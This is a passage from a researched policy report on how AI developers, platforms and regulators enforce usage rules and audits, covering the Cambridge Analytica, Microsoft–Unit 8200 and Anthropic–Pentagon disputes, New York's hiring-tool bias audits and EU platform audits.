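Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policy describes any audit of customers on rules of this second kind, though a private contract could provide for one. Under the policies, customers must have a person review decisions about housing or medical treatment, but whether they do so is largely left to their word. Brands relied on their suppliers' word in much the same way before they began to send monitors. The factory evidence suggests that compliance would be much better on paper than in practice, but this is a guess by analogy, because there are no measurements of how many AI customers do the reviews.

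Some of these duties would be fairly easy to check. Anthropic requires public chatbots to disclose that they are AI, at the start of the chat or in the product itself, and anyone can open one to see whether it does. A developer could send test applicants to the letting agency and see what the agency tells them. Human review is harder to check. A log with a reviewer's name beside every decision proves little, as Abdulrauf Shaikh found when workers at Ali Enterprises told him they had never signed their safety training forms. A developer could learn more by inserting a few obviously wrong recommendations, with the agency's consent and with invented applicants, and counting how many the reviewer corrects. If the reviewer corrects none of them, the review isn't meaningful.

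### The price of looking more closely

Closer monitoring requires the developer to keep and read more of what people tell chatbots, including details of their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Checking the letting agency's reviews would intrude further on privacy, because the developer would need records about applicants who never chose to deal with it. Factory auditors also read workers' personnel files, but this intrusion is milder and lasts only as long as the audit.

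Records that a developer keeps can also reach people outside the company. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other data such as account details, and 28 in emergencies. These are small numbers for a service of ChatGPT's size, and some of the requests probably helped solve serious crimes. The counts don't show how many users each request covered or how often OpenAI complied. Some business customers avoid part of the risk with zero data retention, which leaves the developer less to investigate.

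Enforcement also harms people who lose their accounts by mistake. Even a good classifier can wrongly flag many people, because most users are innocent. A hypothetical service might have 100 million accounts, of which 1 million break the rules. A classifier that catches 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag 900,000 violators and 495,000 innocent users, so more than a third of the flagged accounts would belong to innocent people. A higher threshold for flagging might cut the wrongful flags to 0.1%, or 99,000 people, but if it also lowered detection to 70%, the number of violators missed would rise from 100,000 to 300,000.

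A wrongful ban is a nuisance for a casual user, but it may cause a freelance programmer to miss a deadline, and a company that built its product on one model may lose access for all of its customers at once. No AI Lockout, a campaign for banned users, complains that ordinary people's only route is "a form and silence", while those with a large following can get a company's attention by complaining in public. The campaign will hear mostly from people whose appeals went badly, but readers can't check its complaint against Anthropic's totals, which don't show how long appeals take or whether users receive reasons.

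Milder penalties would help, since a mistaken warning does little harm. Having a person review each flagged account before any ban would also help. Review would spare most of the 495,000 innocent users in the example above from a ban, but an employee would have to read their conversations first.

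## Customers that AI developers could not see or could not easily cut off

Developers' published totals don't show how they treat high-revenue customers or customers whose use they can't observe. The best evidence on both comes from a few public disputes. The oldest, over apps on Facebook, took place years before ChatGPT existed.

### Facebook and the deletion certificates

Facebook lets outside companies build apps that use its members' data, much as AI developers let customers build products on their models. Since at least 2012, its Platform Policy has forbidden app developers to sell that data. In 2014 Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that worked on election campaigns, paid an academic researcher to collect it anyway. About 270,000 people took a personality survey in the researcher's app, which also collected data about their friends, as Facebook then allowed. The researcher gave Cambridge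 Analytica personality profiles of about 30 million Americans, and later sold the firm the underlying names, birthdays and "likes". This account comes from a complaint against Facebook by the US securities regulator, the SEC (2019).

Facebook learned of the transfer from The Guardian, which contacted it before publishing a story in December 2015. Within days, the researcher and Cambridge Analytica admitted transferring the personality scores. Facebook told them to delete the data, and Cambridge Analytica said it had. Six months later, the researcher signed a certificate declaring that he had deleted everything his app collected. In it, he also disclosed that he had handed over the underlying data as well as the scores. Cambridge Analytica signed a similar certificate in April 2017. A signature can't prove that no copy remains, and both signatories had already misled Facebook once.

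In September 2015, Facebook employees who handled political advertising had already asked for an investigation into whether Cambridge Analytica was harvesting data from the site in another way. They called the firm, which was also an advertising client, "sketchy (to say the least)". Facebook did not publicly disclose the violation until March 2018.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2019) said in a second complaint that Facebook usually gave app developers access to data without screening them. Software checked that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but Facebook didn't check whether the policy followed its rules. It relied on penalizing violations after it learned of them, and the severity and speed of the penalties depended partly on how much money the violator brought in. Facebook did not disclose this practice to the outside assessor who had to review its privacy controls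 every two years under an earlier government order. When the company finally investigated in 2018, it couldn't work out where most of the data had gone.

Facebook settled these allegations, so they are not court findings. The Daily Herald reported that the company agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged privacy violations and $100 million to the SEC for allegedly misleading investors. Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt by then.

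Facebook later demanded better evidence from at least one app developer. *Enforcing Our Platform Policies* (Romero, 2019) announced a lawsuit against Rankwave, a South Korean data analytics company. A year later Rankwave settled and accepted an audit and a permanent ban. An audit is much better evidence than a certificate, but Facebook had to sue to get it.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

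Israel's Ministry of Defense uses Microsoft's Azure cloud storage and AI services. In May 2025, after protests about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. Its own reviewers and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

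On 6 August, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). The unit had allegedly stored recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft's terms prohibit this. Nine days after the report, the company announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

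The second review covered only Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* on 25 September that nobody had opened the ministry's files, because the company doesn't read customers' content in this kind of investigation. The records supported parts of The Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions without seeing what the files contained. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources, he wrote, "had information we could not access".

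Microsoft had good reason for not looking at the customer's files, since opening them because of a newspaper article would alarm the hospitals and banks it also serves. But this means its rule against mass surveillance depends on someone else noticing a violation.

The sanction may also have come too late. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to an excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented.

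In May 2026 five rights groups, including Amnesty International and the EFF, a digital rights organisation, asked Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings. Microsoft closed the matter in June with its findings unchanged. The *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* promises stricter reviews before Microsoft signs national security contracts and describes a new channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. The ministry is still a customer. The Decoder, a technology news site, criticised the summary because nobody had examined the data itself.

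### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, now calling itself the Department of War, is about what the rules should be, and neither side's public case depends on the department having broken them. The department began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with it in July 2025. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

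In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive explained why the company thought "lawful" was too weak a limit (Amodei, 2026). The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

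Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that the Pentagon wanted either use and noted that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. But in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, he refused to let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Anthropic replied that its exceptions covered broad areas of use, and that operational decisions belonged to the military.

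The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who decides in a doubtful case. If neither side wanted the prohibited uses, the exceptions themselves should have restricted the Pentagon little. But a commander has reason to worry that a software maker might interpret a rule differently in the middle of an operation, and Anthropic had reason to fear that a limit of "all lawful purposes" would let the Pentagon's lawyers decide what the policy meant.

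In response, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went far beyond cancelling a contract. On 27 February and 3 March, they designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists these measures and calls the government's record justifying them "slim".

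Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August, the California court ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse considers a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case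 Next?*, 2026).

The appeals court majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks that the Pentagon believed its contract allowed (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The majority's reasoning matters for enforcement generally because the customer's fear that the developer would withhold answers helped to justify excluding the developer.

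### What OpenAI can check under its Pentagon contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Trump and Hegseth moved against Anthropic. The contract permits use for all lawful purposes but adds limits on surveillance, weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the contract and claims that the agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified use of AI, including Anthropic's.

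The claim rests mostly on how the Pentagon will access the models. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, so requests pass through safety systems that OpenAI controls and can update. OpenAI expects its classifiers to let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will also follow the work, and OpenAI can terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. These are real advantages over a usage policy that relies on the customer's word.

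The wording of the limits is weaker. The contract bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI argues that the contract locks in today's version of those rules, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon. The second argument is convincing for a drone that may lose its connection, but less so for a system that picks targets from a data centre.

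On 2 March the two sides added surveillance language that bans tracking Americans with commercially acquired data, the practice that worried Amodei. But the ban covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, and classifiers are bad at detecting intent. A request to match names with phone locations may look much the same whether the analyst is following a foreign spy or a domestic protester.

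The cleared staff may notice more than the software detects, though secrecy rules would probably stop them from telling the public. OpenAI may also hesitate to terminate the contract after seeing what happened to Anthropic. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warned that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). OpenAI opposed the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company.

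### Where the developer's view ends

Most customers lack the Pentagon's bargaining power, but some access models in ways that hide part of what they do from the developer. How much the developer can see varies by contract, so the table gives typical arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the developer can still see | What it can do about a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Each request as it arrives; afterwards, billing and volume | Block the answer or close the account, but not go back over old requests |
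| Cloud reseller | Whatever the reseller records and agrees to share | Ask the reseller to act, or stop supplying it |
| Account held by an intermediary | The requests, but often not who is behind them | Close the account, including for the intermediary's honest clients |
| Open-weight model | Nothing once someone has downloaded it | Sue, if it hears of a breach and can identify the user |

**Zero data retention** mostly hides violations that the developer doesn't recognise immediately. If a developer learns in June how to recognise a new kind of fraud, it can search the records it kept from May, but it has no such records for customers with zero retention. Without records, it also can't easily link requests that look harmless individually. An agency might send 10,000 phone transcripts a day for translation, and no single transcript would show whether the calls came from one suspect or a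 whole city.

But the volume of use would be informative. Microsoft judged its Israeli customer by how much storage and AI services the customer used, which a developer can also measure without keeping any text. That gives the developer a reason to ask the customer questions, though it won't prove a violation. A contract could also let the developer keep only the requests that its classifiers flag, which would preserve most of the customer's privacy.

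When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud reseller, the reseller may know who the customer is while the developer knows which uses are dangerous, and each may assume the other is checking. Both also earn money from the customer. The developer's heaviest sanction would be to stop supplying the reseller, but this threat isn't credible because carrying it out would cut off thousands of honest customers to punish one. A contract that requires the reseller to run the developer's classifiers and investigate its warnings would be more effective.

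Intermediaries make it hard to enforce rules about who can be a customer. Amodei wrote that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Such a rule works only if the developer knows who owns or controls the account holder, but a banned firm can buy access through another company in a permitted country. OpenAI now approves some intermediaries in advance, but approval doesn't show who uses the account a year later.

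Open-weight licences can ban uses that the developer has no means of observing. The closest precedent is the data that left Facebook, because a company can't take back a file that someone else has copied. It can ask for a deletion certificate, or sue for an audit as Facebook did with Rankwave, but only if it knows who has the copy. A licence will hardly influence an anonymous criminal, but it may still influence a large company, whose employees might report a breach and whose lawyers would worry about a lawsuit.

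### How far undeclared subcontracting explains these gaps

An AI customer who switches to a less visible way of accessing a model resembles a factory that secretly sends work to another workshop. Access through an intermediary is the closest match, because in both cases the company that agreed to the rules isn't the one doing the work.

The comparison with undeclared subcontracting is misleading because AI developers choose these arrangements, whereas a supplier that subcontracts without telling the brand is usually breaching its contract. Developers offer zero data retention to win customers, sign up resellers to reach more of them, and publish open weights on purpose. They can't plausibly claim to be surprised by the results, as many brands did when they found their labels in the ruins of Rana Plaza.

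Detection also differs. Clothes from a secret workshop eventually come back to the brand, which can compare the number of shirts with the number of sewing machines in the approved factory. A model's text goes to the customer's readers or clients, and the developer may never see where it ends up. But work sent through a reseller still runs on servers that the developer or its partner controls, so they could check it without finding a hidden building if they changed the contract that prevents them from doing so.

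A subcontractor also needs dozens of people to sew, any of whom might talk to a union or a reporter, whereas one person can run an open-weight model alone. Large institutions are more like factories in this respect, since many people would have to know about a surveillance system that an army builds.

### Valuable accounts and easy exits

Prediction 3 was that large customers get more warnings and more time than small ones for the same violation. Facebook's app developers are a better test of this than factories, because many of the developers bought ads from Facebook.

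In a complaint against Facebook, the Department of Justice alleged that in 2013 the company considered a threshold of $250,000 in mobile advertising for deciding which apps would keep their data permissions. Apps above it would be asked to confirm that they needed the data, and apps below it would lose access. This plan didn't concern proven violations, but the department also alleged that Facebook adjusted penalties for violations according to the violator's financial value. These allegations strongly support the prediction, though Facebook settled before any court tested them.

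The Microsoft case also fits, though less clearly. Microsoft discussed the suspension with the ministry, gave it a chance to show that it had followed the terms, and continued to sell it other services. When a developer closes an ordinary user's account, the user may get only an appeal form. But Microsoft's evidence was incomplete, and a cautious company might treat any customer the way Microsoft treated the ministry if disabling a service could disrupt a country's defences. Nobody has published a comparable case with a small customer.

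Anthropic's conduct counts against Prediction 3. It risked a $200 million Pentagon contract over two restrictions, and Amodei says it gave up even more revenue by cutting off Chinese-linked firms. The cut-off also supported the company's public campaign for export controls on chips. Still, a developer that cared only about revenue would have accepted the Pentagon's terms. Prediction 3 may usually hold when staff decide individual cases quietly, but fail when the chief executive has publicly committed the company to a rule.

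According to prediction 4, the threat of losing access makes customers who depend on one developer change their behaviour, while those who can switch move elsewhere. Unit 8200 seems to have moved, if the anonymous sources are right. The Pentagon also had alternatives, with contracts at Google, OpenAI and xAI, and it didn't give in to Anthropic. But both customers are unusually powerful, and neither case shows how a company that had built its product on Claude would react to a warning.

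The cases also qualify prediction 1, that developers will catch a larger share of violations than factory auditors when a single request or short conversation gives the violation away. The prediction doesn't cover stored phone calls, because Microsoft would have had to open the files and learn who the callers were. Facebook could see the requests that apps made for data, but its case shows that better visibility doesn't help if a company puts off acting on what it sees. In October 2013 its managers noted more than 800 billion such requests a month and widespread misuse of permissions to collect data about users' friends. Facebook waited until April 2015 to end that access for most apps, and privately let more than two dozen companies keep it for longer.

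### Who found the violations

Journalists exposed both the Cambridge Analytica transfer and the Israeli unit's use of Azure. In both cases they had sources outside the company responsible for enforcing the rules, and the company confirmed important parts of the story within weeks. Microsoft had looked for violations a few months earlier and found none. Its first review resembles a social audit that finds no violations because the reviewers report honestly on the evidence they are allowed to examine, but that evidence doesn't include the most important facts.

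Employees knew only part of what was happening. Three months before The Guardian reported on Cambridge Analytica, Facebook's advertising staff suspected the firm of a different violation. Microsoft's employees protested about the Israeli contracts largely in response to press reports. The company's new reporting channel could let employees raise such concerns earlier. But the employees who know most about a military customer may hold security clearances from that customer's government, and secrecy law may forbid them to tell even Microsoft what they know. Microsoft is reviewing how it manages such clearances in some countries, which suggests it sees a problem there.

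No victim uncovered either violation. A garment worker knows that she worked 70 hours and can report it if she trusts the person asking. A Facebook user whose friend took a personality quiz had no way of knowing where the data went, and a Palestinian making a phone call couldn't know which company's servers would hold the recording. Complaint lines like the Fair Food Program's depend on victims recognising the violation, so they could help a tenant who learns that a model ranked her application but not someone under secret surveillance.

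Developers find many violations themselves, such as the influence operations that OpenAI disrupted. Publicised cases under-represent these, because a missed violation is more newsworthy than a filter that worked. A newspaper will also investigate an army's cloud contract before it investigates a letting agency. Developers' threat reports are biased in the opposite direction, because each company chooses which of its successes to publish. Neither the press nor these reports cover quiet negotiations with an important customer, unless the negotiations break down publicly, as Anthropic's did. Misuse of open-weight models is probably the most under-represented, since the developer has no records of it and a lone user has no colleagues who might talk to a journalist.

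## Audits already required of hiring algorithms and online platforms

A law can make companies undergo regular outside audits even when no one suspects a violation, whereas a newspaper needs a tip to expose one. New York City has required such audits for automated hiring tools since July 2023. The European Union requires them of the largest online platforms, whose first audits were published in late 2024.

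An audit requirement can fail because an auditor reaches a false conclusion, as auditors in Gujarat did when they reported illegal pollution as legal, or because nobody does the audit. Outsiders can test a false audit report, but if the audit was never done, they have nothing to test and may not know that one was required. New York's main problem is missing audits. In Europe the audits get done, but it is unclear how much they can establish.

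### What New York's bias audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) sets out the conditions for using such software. The software must have had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit must be public, and the employer must notify candidates.

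The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. Its main result is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 80 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so this employer complies as long as it publishes the number.

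Some tools score every candidate instead of selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women did, the ratio is 1, which means the rates are equal. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates and 18 of them are men, 2% of women and 18% of men get interviews. That ratio is 0.11, and the audit doesn't report it. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises the law's measures for this kind of mismatch with how employers use the tools.

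### How employers opt out

The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including human judgment.

Two employers can therefore rent the same software and have different duties. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight needs an audit if nothing else gets more than 30%, but not if a manager's opinion gets 45%. Candidates can't see these weights, and the city can't either unless it investigates. Location can also make coverage unclear. DCWP told auditors that coverage of a fully remote job at a company with offices both in and outside the city depends on a "fact specific analysis".

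Anthropic's usage policy makes it even harder to tell which employers need an audit, because it requires a qualified person to review Claude's employment recommendations. An employer may not need an audit if its reviewers give their own judgment more weight than Claude's. But an employer whose reviewer approves every ranking without reading it can claim that its reviewers do this too, even though it does need an audit.

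Under New York's law, an employer that accepts that it is covered hires and pays its own auditor. The auditor is not allowed a financial stake in the company or the outcome, but it can still hope to be hired again the next year, and factory auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid them. New York's auditors also have trouble getting evidence, because most employers rent their tools and can't inspect the vendor's system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

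### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

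This doesn't mean that 95% of employers broke the law, because some use no such tools and others may not be covered by it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. They also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using the tools for its New York jobs, but it's unclear whether this helped its applicants, since nobody has to measure the bias of human recruiters.

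Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though the employer may have stopped using the tool. The published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are, even if every auditor was honest.

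Employers have a reason to keep bad results private. A posted ratio of 0.7 is useful evidence in a discrimination suit, while the city's penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case can cost much more. The settlement they cite, over software that rejected older applicants, was for $365,000, which is less than a year of maximum fines and so doesn't support their argument. But an employer will also consider how likely each cost is, and Gerchick and colleagues, writing in 2025, knew of no enforcement action under the law.

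### Faults in the audits that employers posted

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, in 44 reports published up to November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report says that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the gap, because not all of that software ranks people. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, which is stronger evidence that audits are missing. The organisations behind the other 12 clearly knew about the law, though some may have stopped using the audited tool.

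In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure can't be compared directly with the nine ratios in 386, because it counts audits and each audit reports many ratios. A single ratio below 0.8 among a dozen acceptable ones is enough to put an audit in the 53%.

Many of the ratios are also unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, but another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculate that 70% of the ratios they could test might be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that the missing applicants all belonged to one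 group. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the figure would be 28%.

Some audits contained no information about real candidates. The rules allow test data when an employer has too little of its own, and 16% of the reports used test data. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number generator, which will tend to show equal treatment whatever the tool does. These auditors apparently thought their method met the requirements, whereas an auditor in Gujarat who made up readings was committing fraud.

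Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP mostly waited for complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The sample was small, only 12 calls according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's article, which also says that the city received two complaints in two years. One test caller was advised to complain to the employer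 accused of the violation, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits.)

As a kind of backcheck, the review also had the Comptroller's staff re-examine 32 companies that DCWP had already examined. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the posting of results. All 32 companies had already published audits, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that should have published one and didn't.

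DCWP fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a way of finding violations without a complaint. It said it lacked resources and evidence that non-compliance is widespread. But the department can hardly find that evidence if complaints get lost and nobody looks for violations. Wright and colleagues had believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that it has this power and rarely uses it.

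The department may become stricter. It now has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions among Levine's early priorities, and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools.

### Annual audits of Europe's largest platforms

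The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates these services, and there were 28 by September 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Each must assess and reduce the risks it creates, for example to children, elections and public security.

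Article 37 of the DSA requires each service to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The auditor must judge with "a reasonable level of assurance" whether the company met all its DSA obligations (*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, 2024).

Large accounting firms got much of the work. In the first round, EY audited Facebook and Instagram and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). The reports listed in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) show that EY also audited Google Search, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat. A firm of that size can afford to lose one client, but it may also hope to sell other services to the companies it audits. Article 37 therefore bans related non-audit work in the year before and the year after the audit, and it bans fees that depend on the result. A company must also change its auditor after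 ten years, although a stricter rotation rule did not prevent false reports in Gujarat.

In principle, auditors of online platforms have much better access than auditors of factories or hiring tools. The platform must open all relevant data and premises to them and answer their questions. But they still depend on the cooperation of its staff, who know best where the data are and what they mean. The public sees less than the auditors do, because companies can remove confidential passages before publishing the reports.

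An audit of a platform ends in an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes provisions that require the auditor to recommend specific measures, and a time for completing them, unless the opinion is positive. One failed obligation makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one obligation gets the same opinion as one that fails 50. The number of negative opinions is therefore a poor measure of how well platforms comply.

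### Judging compliance without a benchmark

A factory auditor with honest time sheets can easily tell whether someone worked more than 60 hours in a week. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets no comparable number for how well a platform must protect teenagers' mental health. Under the EU's audit rules, the platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor may reject them, but then has to find or invent better ones. Two auditors could honestly reach different opinions on the same platform, and it would be hard to call either wrong.

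*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) similarly criticizes American and European law for often leaving unclear what it means to audit an AI system. Some auditors who worked under New York's law told Groves and colleagues that its room for interpretation could let bad actors choose whatever data or methods suited them.

Even a clear duty can be difficult to audit. *Doing Audits Right?* concentrates on sampling and the legal analysis of content, both of which an auditor needs to estimate how much illegal material a platform misses. If one post in 1,000 is illegal, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about two illegal posts, far too few to estimate how many the platform fails to remove. A sample of posts that users have reported will contain more illegal material but leave out any that nobody reported. Either way, a lawyer has to decide which posts are illegal,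 and the answer may differ between EU countries.

### Compared with factory audits

| | Factory social audit | Hiring tools in New York | Largest platforms in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | Pay, hours, safety and other parts of a code | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | All the company's duties under the DSA |
| Who decides that an audit is due | Usually the buyer | In practice, the employer | The European Commission, by designating the service |
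| Who pays | The factory or the buyer | The employer or the tool's vendor | The platform |
| Who can read the result | The factory's customers | Anyone, if the employer posts it | Anyone, apart from confidential passages |
| What a violation can cost | Orders | $500 to $1,500 a day | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

Whether an audit goes missing depends mainly on who decides that it is due. New York has no list of employers that use hiring tools, so it cannot tell which of them have skipped an audit. Some plants in Gujarat also filed no report, but the regulator had a list and could see which ones. The European Commission has a list of platforms too, so a missing audit would be obvious.

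Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover any tool that scores or ranks job seekers, however little weight the employer claims to give it, which would remove the easiest excuse for not doing an audit. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit their audits to a central public archive. This would make overdue renewals easy to spot but wouldn't reveal employers that had never submitted an audit. Vendors could identify those employers from their customer lists, but the city has little power over vendors based elsewhere.

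The EU's fines are large enough to matter to any company. For a firm with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $3 billion. But the Commission imposes fines after its own investigation, and a negative opinion from an auditor doesn't automatically lead to a fine. Like a factory's auditor, the platform's auditor only reports its findings. Neither regime can test prediction 5, that auditors chosen and paid by the audited company report fewer serious problems, because there are no independently assigned auditors to compare them with.

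### ChatGPT comes under the regime

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first generative AI service designated under these rules. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so its first audit is still to come. Its search function had 159.1 million EU users, more than three times the threshold for designation, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026).

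It isn't yet clear how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering information retrieval but not conversation. The Commission's reasoning, as reported in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*, sounds broader, because it refers to ChatGPT's ability to respond to users' questions, "including by searching the web". If a teenager asks about a dangerous diet, ChatGPT may search the web or answer from its training, and the teenager may not notice which. An auditor who could examine only the searches would miss many of the conversations in which harm is most likely.

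The DSA also requires online services to enforce their own terms diligently and proportionately. If the audit covers that duty, an outside firm may see how OpenAI applies its usage policy, including how it decides bans and appeals. However, OpenAI will choose and pay the firm.

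## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

The EU's audit of ChatGPT will examine a service that the public already uses. Outsiders have a harder time examining how a developer trains its next model, or what its staff do with models it hasn't released. Until an Illinois law begins to require annual audits in 2028, outsiders mostly get this access when a developer invites them, on terms the two sides negotiate.

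METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, has received many of these invitations. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

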